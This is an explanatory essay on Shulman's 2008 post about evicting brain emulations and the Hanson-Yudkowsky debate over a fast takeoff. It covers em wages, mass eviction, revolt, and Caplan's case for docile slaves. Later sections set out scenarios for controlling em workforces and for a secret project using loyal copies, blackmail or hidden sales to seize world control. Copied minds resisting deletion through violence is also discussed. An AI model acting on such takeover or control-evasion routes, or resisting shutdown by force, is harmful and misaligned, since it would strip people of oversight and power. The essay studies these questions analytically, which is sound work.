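# Carl Shulman's 2008 post "'Evicting' Brain Emulations"

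## What were Hanson, Yudkowsky and Shulman arguing about in November 2008?

Carl Shulman published "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a blog post of about 1,000 words, on Overcoming Bias on 23 November 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, were then debating on the blog how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. Shulman's post concerns an economy in which most workers are software copies of human minds. He argued that such copies would have strong reasons to resist being deleted when better ones became available, and that any method reliable enough to make them submit would also let one group use them to rule the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from the debate and many of the participants' comments.

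### What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation, or em, is software that copies a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Hanson called ems "bots" in his November 2008 post and "uploads" in earlier writing. The fullest technical account at the time was *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that Hanson had announced on Overcoming Bias a month before his post. According to the report, making an em would take a very detailed scan of a brain, a way to turn the scan into a working model of the cells and their connections, and a computer big enough to run the model.

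The scan has to be fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres, which can be 50 nanometres across or less. Experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The most likely method was to preserve the brain chemically, slice it and image the slices with an electron microscope, which destroys the original. Such images show which cells connect but reveal much less about their chemistry. In 2008 nobody knew whether a modeller could work out from shape alone how each connection behaves.

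The hardware needed to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the emulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model tracking the firing of every neuron would need about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and one tracking the electrical state of each small compartment of each cell about 10^22. They put Roadrunner, the Los Alamos supercomputer of 2008, at 1.7 × 10^15. Extrapolating from past trends, they expected a computer able to run the first model to cost a million dollars between 2019 and 2042, and one able to run the second between 2033 and 2068.

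Emulating a brain would not require understanding how it thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, an essay that supplied much of the later scenario, Hanson (1994) compared the job to moving a program onto a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing what the program is for. Sandberg and Bostrom spell out the assumption behind this comparison, that events in a brain below some level of detail make no difference to what the brain does. They concede that emulation may be infeasible if there is no such level.

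An em would start with a human's abilities and motives, but as a worker it would be very unlike a human because its owner could copy it. Raising and educating a person takes decades, whereas a copy of a trained em could start work at once. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), Hanson guessed that the first em might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. An employer could train a few ems intensively and then use the best of them as a template, the scanned and trained mind from which many identical ems are copied.

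The owner could also run an em faster by paying for more hardware. An em's speedup is how many times faster than a human it runs. Hanson worked out an example, assuming computers built from molecular machinery, in which an em with a body seven millimetres tall had a speedup of about 260. That em would experience a year in about a day and a half of ordinary time.

### Would one project pull far ahead?

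Ems were one case within a wider dispute. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign its own thinking might improve so quickly that the project that built it would far outpace the rest of the world. The debaters called this very fast rise in capability, driven by machines improving machines, "foom" or "hard takeoff". If it happened, that one system's goals would matter enormously to everybody else, and Yudkowsky researched how to make those goals good ("Friendly", in his usage). Hanson expected rivals to copy, buy or rediscover each improvement, so the leader would grow rich but many other powers would remain.

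Hanson had opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly uses its own tools to improve its tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who had much the same idea of tools that improve tools, and whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart saw the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

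Yudkowsky preferred the precedent of humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and diverged only a few million years ago, yet only humans now have cities. Hanson's explanation, which suited his own view, was that useful genes cannot cross from one species to another, while farmers and manufacturers could watch and imitate each other, so their leads were far smaller. Yudkowsky answered that the coming changes would be to "brainware", and that a human cannot install an improved cortical algorithm bought off the shelf. Hanson replied that perhaps humans could not, but asked why other AIs would not adopt it.

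On this point, the historical record favours Hanson for innovations that people could learn from one another. The only case of a change to the brain itself favours Yudkowsky, though he admitted that he was arguing from a sample of one. Ems don't fit neatly into either category because they are both human minds and software. Yudkowsky considered plain ems to be no foom at all, "just more of the same but faster". He added that any technique good enough to make them a thousand times cheaper to run without driving them mad would also be good enough to make them smarter.

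Nobody could settle the argument by appealing to a field of experts. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that Hanson's views were outliers among futurists and computer scientists, and Yudkowsky's among AI researchers. According to another comment, almost no one else had detailed opinions about the social effects of emulation.

### Hanson's scenario

"Emulations Go Foom", which Hanson posted on 22 November, considers only brain emulations, or ems, and starts with investors. An em that costs more to run than a human's wage has little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought society might benefit from funding an attempt with a one per cent chance of success even if it cost a trillion dollars, but that no investor able to spend that much would believe in it. He expected dozens of groups to take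 such a gamble once it cost less than a billion. Most would fail within a decade, and the others would learn from those failures what not to try. Eventually some project would produce an em that was "clearly sane and cooperative".

Hanson found it hard to see how that project could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. He expected news of the success to attract huge investment, and he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought the rivals would not have to start again with a new approach. This was a judgement about engineering that nobody had yet done, and he conceded that the rivals would need time to retool if there were many approaches. But an em running a thousand times faster than a person could do a thousand years of work in a year, and Shulman argues in his companion post that the leader would use that work to improve its ems.

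In Hanson's account, the leader next tries to make the em cheaper. Engineers cut corners in the software, checking each time that the em is still sane. The first gains come easily and reduce costs by several orders of magnitude, but further gains quickly become hard to find. Most of the improvement comes in many small steps, which supports his case because a rival can pick these up piecemeal and no single secret is extremely valuable.

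In Hanson's scenario, some project starts selling ems to the public once they cost much less than the wages, adjusted for speedup, of a profession whose members are available to scan. Selling risks leaks, but Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible. The market would still take months or years to adjust, because regulators have to approve the product and firms have to reorganise around it. Different groups might be the first to make an em, the first to sell one and the first to make them very cheap. Hanson could not see the leader taking over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel. At most, he thought a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

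After that, fast ems work on improving computer chips and ems themselves, and the whole economy speeds up. Hanson had estimated the speedup in IEEE Spectrum. Farming and industry had each raised the growth rate between 60- and 250-fold, and if ems did the same, the world economy, which now doubles in about fifteen years, would double in weeks or months. He expected growth to settle at the new rate, with ems and their owners dominating the economy.

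The post does not cover wages, so that part of the scenario comes from Hanson's 1994 essay, published in the magazine *Extropy* under the subtitle "The crack of a future dawn". An em who works as a contract lawyer and has no strong feelings about being copied will let someone pay for a copy of her if the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. She may agree even if the copy has to start out in debt for its own hardware. The same reasoning applies to each further copy for as long as the wage stays above her minimum. Most ems might refuse to think this way, but a handful who accept it can fill the market, and the wages of contract lawyers then fall to about the lowest sum that any one of these ems will work for. A large share of all contract lawyers would by then be copies of a single person.

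The minimum wage ems will accept also falls, because ems willing to work for less make more copies. Lenders look for these ems because they are the most likely to repay, so their outlook on life spreads through the population. In principle, wages fall to subsistence level, where they cover only the cost of the hardware an em runs on. Hanson did not regard this as a disaster for the ems, because he argued that they would have chosen many poor copies over one rich one, as parents choose children over leisure.

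The outlook is excellent for capital holders, meaning any human or em who owns hardware, training or other investments and lives on the return. Human wages fall along with em wages, but total wealth rises, and a person with shares in the firms that lend to ems could, as Hanson put it, "stop working, yet get richer and richer". This depends on ems continuing to pay their debts. Hanson considered the possibility that they would refuse and seize their creditors' property, but answered that people do not generally worry that their children will refuse to repay student loans. He advised integrating ems into ordinary society and not treating them as property.

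### Where the word "eviction" comes from

The first readers of "Emulations Go Foom" asked whether the ems would be slaves. Hanson responded by adding to the post a passage from his IEEE Spectrum article that lists the possible legal positions of cheap robots, including ems. They might be illegal and undocumented, or legal slaves of their makers or owners. They might also be free minds who face "repossession" if they do not pay their debts, or "eviction" from bodies they rent. Hanson thought his economic conclusions would be much the same in each case, and said in the comments that he preferred free ems who rent or borrow.

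Eviction means removing an em from its hardware because it can no longer pay the rent. Hanson used the word, also in quotation marks, as early as 1994, when he described a copy made for a risky venture that runs out of money and has to be "evicted" from its brain and body. He wrote that many people would regard this as death, but others might think it not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since another copy would survive and only the experiences since the copying would be lost. He expected selection to favour ems who held the second view. Shulman takes the word from the 2008 passage and asks what happens when the landlord has to evict millions of ems at once.

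### The order of the posts

Shulman was then in his mid-twenties. Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists four short posts he had written for Overcoming Bias by that point, and no formal papers. Fourteen months later he gave a talk in Oxford, Shulman (2010), *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The notice for the talk describes him as an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It says he had a philosophy degree from Harvard, had spent time at New York University's law school and had worked at the hedge fund Clarium Capital.

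On 22 November, Shulman began replying to Hanson in the comments under "Emulations Go Foom" and published the companion post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff". The two Shulman posts make different arguments. In the companion post, he argues that the first project with cheap ems could use them as its engineers and so improve very fast, perhaps using a government's computers. In "Evicting", he accepts Hanson's world of many competing producers for the sake of argument and asks whether the owners in it could keep what they own.

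Hanson and Shulman argued in the comments on the companion post before "Evicting" appeared. Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion, Shulman answered at length, and Hanson protested that he could not win "a word war of attrition" against ever longer replies. He challenged Shulman to write a clear and concise summary of the key argument, which the blog would publish and he would answer. "Evicting" was published on 23 November. It is labelled a follow-up to the companion post and does not mention the challenge.

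Hanson replied on 24 November with "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He acknowledged that in his scenario ems live on near-subsistence incomes and millions of copies are evicted once their training is obsolete, but he denied that such a world would need unusually obedient minds.

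## Why would owners of emulations risk losing everything?

Shulman's "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" starts from Hanson's scenario, in which wages are near subsistence. An em that owns capital can invest it in hardware to rent out or in training better ems, but it gets the same return as any other investor. An em without capital earns only enough to subsist.

Shulman argues that very productive ems would lose the advantage that very productive people have now, because their talent stops being scarce once someone can copy it. An investor paying for a scan can choose among several suitable people, one paying for training can choose among several ems, and a landlord can rent to any em with the money. Any of them can turn away a person or em who asks for more than rivals do, so most of the gain from a superb programmer goes to the investors.

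### How a small advantage displaces millions

A human worker who is five per cent better than her colleague earns a little more, but both keep their jobs because the better worker can only be in one place. Copying emulations removes that limit. Suppose that an Alice, copied from one template, earns 1.00 for every hour she occupies a unit of hardware, and a Bob, copied from another, earns 1.05. Hardware is scarce, so new Bobs keep bidding for it until the rent reaches 1.05, which no Alice can pay. The Bobs take the whole market, but they still end up at subsistence because the extra 0.05 goes to their landlords.

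At first the better templates would come mainly from new scans. Later, Shulman thought, training would matter more. Teaching every copy separately would be very wasteful, and ems earning subsistence wages couldn't take thousands of hours off to study. Instead, a capital holder would lend the money to train one em in a new programming language or accounting rule, copy the trained em, and recover the loan with interest from the copies' wages. As an illustration, a 2,000-hour course works out to 7.2 seconds per copy if there are a million copies, while retraining a million existing ems separately would take two billion hours.

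When training costs so little per copy, even a modest change in the market justifies new training, and the newly trained emulations replace their untrained peers on the hardware. Shulman expected "wave after wave" of such replacements. A trained emulation might even be a copy of the one it replaces. An owner could teach the new language to a single Alice and copy her a million times. The Alice line would survive, but a million untrained Alices would lose their places on the hardware.

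Most of the population would therefore be poor and would expect to die fairly soon, when a better-trained template priced them out. Yudkowsky had already doubted that ems would put up with being "milked and traded around" for more than a week of ordinary time. Shulman thought this understated the problem, because the law would let owners kill ems who could not pay their debts.

### The Alices and the Bobs

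Shulman imagines a Google server farm that houses millions of programmers, all copied from a template named Alice and expert in one programming language. A newer language replaces it, and Bobs who know the new one offer to do the same work for less. The Alices know that Google will soon evict them, which Shulman calls "the genocide of a tightly knit group of millions". They can accept eviction, or they can use politics and violence to get enough capital to keep existing. Many other emulations can still pay their rent but expect to be evicted later, so they have a reason to help the Alices.

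Shulman argues that legal title would not protect the owners, because the capacity for political or violent action usually goes with numbers, ability and access to weapons more than with formal control over capital. In Hanson's world the ems have the numbers and the ability, and some of them may be soldiers. Shulman concludes that the owners will probably lose their property unless they can reliably make ems obey even at the cost of the ems' own lives, by coercion or by controlling what ems want.

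Hanson had already rejected the idea of unusually obedient ems. He wrote that projects seeking profit would scan people for sanity and earning power, that such people were "unlikely to be pathologically loyal", and that their copies would not cooperate well enough to support strong cartels. Shulman ends the post by arguing that Hanson's own scenario requires such obedience. For humans to keep their wealth in it, ems must be so obedient and controllable that "whole lineages will regularly submit to genocide", even though nearly everyone else expects the same thing to happen to them soon. But if owners can achieve that much control, somebody could also use a controlled em population "to aggressively create a global singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

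### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that, historically, people with an ordinary range of personalities in poor cultures have accepted genocide, mass slavery, the starvation of the poor, and the killing of slaves and old people who could no longer work. Most of those cultures were not totalitarian. He wrote that "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well," and regarded modern revulsion at such deaths as a luxury of rich societies.

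Hanson named no particular culture, and it matters who accepted the killings. Neighbours may have tolerated them even if the victims resisted, and in Shulman's case most of the population are future victims. Hanson also later reported evidence that counts against his point. In *The Future of Slavery*, a 2016 survey of the economics of slavery on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that working slaves to death led to more revolts.

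On the other hand, being in the majority isn't enough to win a revolt. Hanson's survey put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the US South, but Bradley Hansen's *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) corrected this to a range from at least 25 per cent in Tennessee to as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. So owners kept their property even in a state where most people were slaves. But they did it by armed force, and Shulman had allowed that coercion might work.

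Hanson expected lenders to see the danger coming. Where ems were free, the owner of a body might have to promise whatever retirement an em required before it would accept the loan, "perhaps immortality in some cheap slow-speed virtual reality". He also listed six ways to avoid revolts without slavery:

1. Fit bodies with hardware that can track and disable any that are due for repossession.
2. Bring in better versions slowly, so that rebels find it hard to agree on a moment to act.
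3. Avoid housing copies that will become obsolete together on neighbouring hardware.
4. Prefer lineages trained in several ways, so that one obsolete skill does not end the line.
5. Train ems that have no history of revolt, even in simulated revolts.
6. Let other copies of the same mind be the owners who pull the plug.

Slow replacement conflicts with the competition that makes evictions necessary. In the illustration above, a landlord who keeps the Alices on to keep the peace gives up five per cent of the rent while rivals collect it. Owners would have to agree to go slowly, or each would have to fear revolt enough to accept the lost rent. Training a lineage in several trades fits competition better because it costs so little per copy. It preserves the lineage, but an Alice who knows only the old language would still be evicted.

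Shulman replied in the comments that he had thought about these methods and agreed that they could sustain many kinds of society, including Hanson's. His point was that Hanson's scenario implied powerful methods of control. Hanson did not think that repossessing bodies, as lenders now repossess cars, or checking that a job candidate has a peaceful work history was so powerful. By then both thought owners could probably prevent revolt, but they disagreed about what else the same methods would let somebody do.

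Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether the ems had consented. Hanson argued that possible people, if they could take part in the bargain, would prefer a chance at a short life to no life. Shulman objected that people who don't yet exist can't take part in current deals. The risk of revolt depends on whether an Alice still accepts the bargain on the day of the eviction, when she has already had the benefit and only the loss remains.

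### Who would pay for retirement?

Retiring ems at a slow speed costs little if the cost of running an em falls in proportion to its speed. Hanson (2016), in his book on the scenario, *The Age of Em*, thinks this holds down to about a millionth of human speed. If a million Bobs have just replaced a million Alices, retiring the Alices at a thousandth of normal speed would take only as much hardware as running 1,000 ems at normal speed, which is a thousandth of what the Bobs use.

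Each later wave of retired emulations adds to the hardware needed. If the workforce stayed at a million, the retired would need as much hardware as the workers after a thousand waves. As long as the workforce doubles between waves, though, the retired never outnumber the current workers and never need more than a tenth of one per cent as much hardware.

But most of the ems in Hanson's book live much shorter lives than that. He said in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) that ems typically run at 1,000 times human speed and that most are "spurs", copies that last only a few hours before they end or retire. Suppose each spur works for ten hours of its own time and then retires at a thousandth of its working speed. A machine running one spur after another would produce enough retired spurs to fill a second machine every ten hours of real time. Even an economy that doubled every month could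 not add machines that fast. Spurs would have to retire at far slower speeds or end, and in the book most of them end. Hanson expects ems not to regard this as death.

Someone has to keep paying for longer-lived ems. An em earning only subsistence wages cannot save, so the money must come from its lender, a wage somewhat above subsistence, or taxes. Hanson conceded in 2008 that competition would push against all three, because em cultures that could avoid such guarantees and still have few revolts "should have a substantial competitive advantage".

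A retired em would also struggle to enforce the promise. At a thousandth of human speed, it experiences less than nine hours in an ordinary year, while typical working ems experience a thousand years. Hanson writes that the instability of em civilisation limits how long a slow retiree can expect to live, and he guesses that the em era may last only a year or two. An Alice could reasonably doubt that such "immortality" was worth much.

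Storage would be cheaper still. Hanson expects ems to be able to afford to archive a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, so a landlord could stop an Alice without erasing her and restart her if demand for her language returned. Shulman treats eviction as killing, but the Alices would have much less reason to fight if they regarded it as a long sleep with some chance of waking.

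### Would owners choose docile minds?

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, argued that owners would not have to bargain with their ems. In his 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for the economics website Econlib, he asked why employers who could copy anyone would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve.

In July, Caplan argued that self-interested owners would enslave ems. Most humans, and therefore their laws, would not regard ems as human. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and nothing would then stop owners from choosing slavery. Apart from morals and law, the only reason for an owner not to treat workers as slaves is that the owner doesn't know how much they can do. With ems, an owner could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and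 hold the rest to that standard. Because owners would select ems for docility, as farmers breed animals, Caplan saw "little reason to fear organized rebellion". He doubted that ems would be conscious, so he considered this a great outcome.

Hanson's most direct answer, on Overcoming Bias, was that employers value docility but value other things more. A few actors, musicians, athletes and writers now supply the whole world, and they are not extremely docile even though their employers can pick from everyone alive. In *The Future of Slavery* he added that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive. Slave owners used pain and full control for work like rowing galleys or picking cotton. They gave slaves in complex jobs more discretion, and often some income, because those jobs depended on motivation and gave more chances for sabotage. Hanson expected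 most em jobs to be complex and debt to motivate ems well enough. In *The Age of Em* he also argues that low wages would leave slave owners little profit.

Caplan objected that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. This one example suggests that terror can make people do skilled work, but not that those people are docile. An owner who rules by terror also has more reason to fear rebellion.

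Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about whether humans would recognise ems as fellow creatures. Hanson cited a survey published in *Science* in 2007, in which 2,400 people compared the mental capacities of 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. One factor, covering capacities such as pain, fear, joy and consciousness, explained 88 per cent of the variation. He inferred that people would judge ems by how they acted, not by what they were made of, and offered to bet $10,000 on the results of a larger survey. Caplan declined because he doubted that survey answers would predict much about behaviour. Hanson also argued, and repeated in *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans would destroy the brain, either the first people scanned would be volunteers who expected decent treatment, or somebody would have to kill people for their scans.

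Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, doubted that humans could supervise such slaves. An owner who checked on typical ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their time. Real control would pass to em managers, and he was less sure that these managers would sympathise with humans than with the ems who worked for them.

Caplan's position supports the second half of Shulman's dilemma, in which control works. In a summary for Econlib, he wrote that humans would stay in charge of robot-like AIs, but that ems with human psychology would "probably do terrible things" to the first humans to meet them. If he is right about selection, owners have little to fear from their ems, and the remaining danger is that an owner uses an obedient workforce against everyone else.

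Caplan estimated in his review that if each generation of human-like ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over one human year would be around 40 per cent. That figure requires about 100 em generations a year. At Hanson's typical em speed there would be about 33 generations of thirty years each, and the chance would be roughly 15 per cent. Caplan offered no evidence for the 0.5 per cent. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson said he had offered humans "a reasonable hope" of surviving as retirees, which was different from telling them not to worry. In October, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 per cent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year, and Hanson commented that he had meant 30 per cent at most.

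Hanson argues against Caplan that ems would keep ordinary human personalities, but if they did, it would be harder for him to dismiss the revolt Shulman describes. He can hold that ems would be like ordinary people and also that they wouldn't revolt only if willingness to be deleted is a narrow trait, so that an em could bargain hard over its work and still not much mind when one copy is deleted.

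### Which premises matter most?

The economic premises supply the motive for revolt, and they are weaker for some jobs than for others. Hanson pointed out to one of Caplan's readers that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A newly copied Bob would lack that knowledge, so a five per cent advantage might not be enough to displace an experienced Alice. The premises are also weaker for fast ems. Hanson estimates that an em's useful career lasts perhaps a century of subjective time, and in *The Age of Em* the ems whose jobs change before their careers end are those slower than 1,000 times human speed. Most fast Alices would therefore retire before a new language arrived.

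Ems would also revolt only if they minded deletion about as much as people mind dying. An em is a copy of a human, and most humans would fight for their lives, so Shulman has the better starting assumption. The selection Hanson described in 1994 could plausibly change that attitude. Hanson's argument is strongest for a spur, which loses a few hours of memories while a nearly identical copy continues. It is much weaker for an Alice who has twenty years of her own memories and whose whole line is about to be deleted.

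Finally, the ems who object to eviction must be able to act together. Copies of one mind would easily trust and predict each other. But at any moment most ems can still pay their rent, and the Bobs have their places because the Alices were removed. An em soldier ordered to clear the server farm would have to decide whether his own eviction, perhaps years away, was reason enough to change sides.

Hanson argues that human owners would be safe, since people today don't rob the retired, partly because robbing them would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on. Ems who own property or expect a pension would have the same reason not to rob the owners. Ems at bare subsistence with no pension would lack that reason, so a retirement promise they believed would probably protect owners better than any of the six devices.

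## Could control of emulations give one group power over the world?

Shulman's post does not argue for its last step, from control of ems to a singleton, and control alone would not guarantee one. A landlord who can remotely switch off an Alice's body can evict her, but that power does not ensure that she would fight for him loyally. The scenario also has many competing producers. If each has obedient ems, they may hold one another in check, as countries with obedient armies do now. A singleton would require either one group with a long enough lead to disarm its rivals or an agreement among the rivals on a common authority.

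In the companion post and in the comments under "Emulations Go Foom", Shulman argued that one group could gain the lead. In his 2010 paper on superorganisms, he described how rivals might reach an agreement.

### A government project with loyal copies

In the comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Shulman described a scenario that goes much further than the British-style dominance Hanson allowed for. A government controls a large share of the world's computers and develops emulation in a project like the Manhattan Project. It scans only a few people, chosen for intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests copies of them exhaustively, some to destruction, and regularly replaces working copies with fresh ones from the saved scan so that their loyalty cannot drift.

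Some of these ems operate military robots and vehicles, and others watch the human population. The government no longer has to fear a revolt, and a foreign attack would mean nuclear war, as it would today. The remaining ems work at a thousand or a million times human speed to improve the emulation software. After billions of person-years of work, they build new infrastructure within days, and the government extends its control to the rest of the planet.

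In this scenario, the government has the kind of control it needs for conquest because it picks its ems for loyalty from the start. The last stage is the weakest part of the scenario, because research can become factories and weapons in days only if manufacturing is also extremely fast. Elsewhere in the comments, Shulman assumes automated nanotechnology that might double its capacity in much less than a week. Without such fast manufacturing, other nuclear powers would have time to respond.

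Shulman did not think a private company could keep control of brain emulation for long. Emulations would drive wages below what humans need to live on and upset the military balance, so he expected any American or Chinese president who understood this to nationalise the company. He thought governments were less likely to leave emulation in private hands than to let citizens own nuclear missiles.

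In the companion post, he nevertheless considers how a company might escape notice. It could sell music, books and computer games made by its ems online through an existing firm, without saying who made them. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives anonymously and prove that it had ems by producing complex original text almost instantly. It might then get their computers through persuasion, lavish promises or blackmail.

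### How fast could the leader improve its ems?

The companion post turns on a change in who does the research. A project that can run an em for less than a human's wage no longer has to recruit scarce experts. It can copy its own best engineers, and the only limit is the computers they run on. Shulman describes this with three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years already spent on improving ems.
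- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e* is efficiency, the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Shulman treats the project's hardware, *h*, as fixed in the short run, while efficiency, *e*, depends on knowledge, *s*. The project has *h* × *e* researchers at work, so knowledge grows at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* · *e*(*s*).

Shulman gives no numbers, but an example shows what the equation implies. Suppose that 10,000 researcher-years of work have brought efficiency to 1, so that one unit of hardware runs one researcher. A project with 1,000 units could then run 1,000 researchers, about as many as a large human team. A government that hands over its server farms might provide ten million units, enough for ten million researchers, which is consistent with the "many millions of copies" Shulman expected.

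| How efficiency grows | First doubling with 1,000 units | First doubling with 10 million units | Later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the square root of *s* | 20 years | 17.5 hours | Each takes twice as long as the one before |
| In proportion to *s* | 6.9 years | 6 hours | Each takes the same time |
| As the square of *s* | 2.9 years | 2.6 hours | Each takes about 30 per cent less time than the one before |

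Shulman writes that raising *h* tenfold above the level needed for steady growth would produce "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". His equation does not support this claim as stated. With *h* fixed, ten times the hardware produces the same sequence of improvements in a tenth of the time. Whether the doublings speed up or slow down depends only on how *e* grows with *s*.

Calendar time still matters greatly to rivals. With ten million units, ems become about 250 times more efficient in six months even in the square-root case, while a rival with 1,000 human researchers gains 2.5 per cent. If efficiency grew only with the logarithm of *s*, the leader's gain in that time would be about ninefold. Hanson himself expected several orders of magnitude of easy gains before progress became hard, so a leader with this much hardware might make most of them before anyone caught up.

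These figures are almost certainly too high, because the equation treats all researcher-years as equal. Ten million researchers working for one hour count for as much as 1,000 researchers working for nearly fourteen months, even though much research has to happen in sequence. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in a 2013 technical report. According to its summary, *New report*, human groups seem to gain problem-solving ability inefficiently as they grow. One of its examples is the chess match Garry Kasparov won against "The World", a team of thousands who voted on their moves.

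Ems could avoid some of this loss by working faster instead of in greater numbers. If running costs rise in proportion to speed, the same hardware could run 10,000 ems at 1,000 times human speed, and each could do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Shulman imagined an em studying for a century in eight hours and then splitting into a million copies.

Experiments are harder to speed up. Checking that a cheaper em stays sane for a month takes 44 minutes at a speedup of 1,000, but the test subjects need hardware that the researchers could otherwise use. Work that requires fresh brain tissue or a new chip factory still happens at ordinary speed. The equation doesn't include these constraints, so it works best for the corner-cutting in software that Hanson also expected, and is little help in estimating how soon the leader could have better computers or weapons.

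### Could the leader keep its advantage?

Hanson first responded to the companion post by arguing that making a product at a profit gives a firm wealth, which anybody can invest in research, but no special advantage in finding further improvements. Yudkowsky answered that the leader gets its em researchers wholesale. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, which is what an owner gives up by using something instead of selling it or renting it out.

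Suppose an em engineer costs $10 an hour to run and would rent for $100 an hour. If the leader puts her to work on research, it gives up the $100 an hour it could have charged, which is what a rival would pay to hire her. Hanson added that if firms gained so much by buying from themselves, they would merge into large cooperatives, but conglomerates often do better after a break-up.

He is right about a world in which ems are for rent, but Shulman was describing an earlier period, when only one project knows how to make a cheap em and a rival cannot hire one at any price. Shulman also thought that selling ems would soon reveal how to make them, because nobody could rely on intellectual property rights to protect the secret. Even a leader that cared only about profit might therefore prefer to improve its product before selling it.

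James Miller, another guest contributor to the debate, objected that a rival with good prospects could borrow all the money it needed. But money would not give the rival the missing design. Shulman replied that lenders would also have to expect repayment, and that no court could enforce a debt against a borrower that had won an intelligence explosion.

How long the secret lasts is therefore crucial. Shulman pointed out that companies often keep technical secrets for a few months and that armies have kept some for much longer. He argued that Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project from scientists who sympathised with communism, while efforts to keep secrets from the Nazis were more successful. Hanson said he had never denied that people can keep secrets and had claimed only that human projects leak far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees.

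Loyal ems would help keep the project secret only once they existed. Before then, the project would employ thousands of ordinary people, any of whom might leave or talk. But Hanson also allowed that the leader might be about a year ahead, and under Shulman's assumptions a year is more than enough time to take the easy gains. Leaks would protect rivals only if they could use the information before the leader had taken those gains.

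Hanson doubted that copies would cooperate, asking, "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" Shulman answered that the copies could vote on disputes, enforce the results on one another and regularly return to earlier saved states. He added that they would know that breaking up would lead to the competitive world they wanted to prevent. Hanson conceded that one could imagine an economically powerful Stalin running such a project, and suggested that everyone agree to avoid it. Shulman replied that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run one the same way if they feared the alternative enough.

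After "Evicting" appeared, Shulman asked Hanson to estimate how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use these methods to establish a singleton. Hanson gave no estimate. He said Shulman seemed to have a detailed model of how a world regime would arise and needed to convince people of it. Shulman replied that he did have such a model, but would need several posts to explain it. The exchange ended before either man had made his case on the central point of the dilemma.

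Hanson later identified conditions in which he would worry more. In "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008, he wrote that the transition could go fairly smoothly if scanning and cell modelling were ready before computers were cheap enough. But if one group made the last breakthrough in modelling when computing was already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth. In a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street (transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky), he said emulation is unusual in this respect because an almost correct emulation is useless, while a working one is as capable as a person and its makers can run as many copies as they can afford. He expected cheap computing to arrive last, so he thought this danger relatively unlikely.

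In Shulman's equation, cheap computing gives the leader a large *h* while no other project knows how to use it for emulation. If computing power is the last obstacle, several projects will have working designs before any of them can run ems in large numbers, and falling prices will help them all at once. The case for a decisive lead is therefore much stronger if the last obstacle is scientific.

### Would anybody use such a lead to take over?

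Shulman argued that self-interest would no longer restrain a government with this much power. Rulers usually gain by sparing other groups because they can trade with them or tax them, but that gain disappears once people's work is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. He expected most governments in this position to disarm others and to kill only where they thought it necessary to stop a rival.

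Hanson called these comments "crazy paranoid rants" and wrote a parody in which a speaker demands that his side annihilate an enemy before the enemy annihilates it. Shulman rejected the comparison. He wrote that he did not think peace was impossible, but that if a winner-take-all technology was in sight, states would need treaties backed by inspection, which he preferred, or would have to trust the leading developer.

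Hanson developed his objection in "Total Tech Wars", arguing that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, so careless talk of total war can start one. People can describe almost any new technology as a race, and governments have wasted money on many such races because they overestimated the advantage of being first. He asked why emulation would be different from other technologies that cut costs, and he hoped that emulation companies would seek profits and come to depend on each other.

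Yudkowsky replied that self-fulfilling expectations are a danger only in the middle one of three cases. If progress is smooth enough, nobody can take over even if everyone keeps secrets. If it is steeper, one participant can pull ahead unless the participants share what they learn. If there are sudden jumps, somebody will be able to take over even after everyone has shared. He also gave an example of how even a short lead could matter. If ems run at 10,000 times human speed, a group that has a new improvement fifty minutes before anybody else gets nearly a year of subjective time to build on it.

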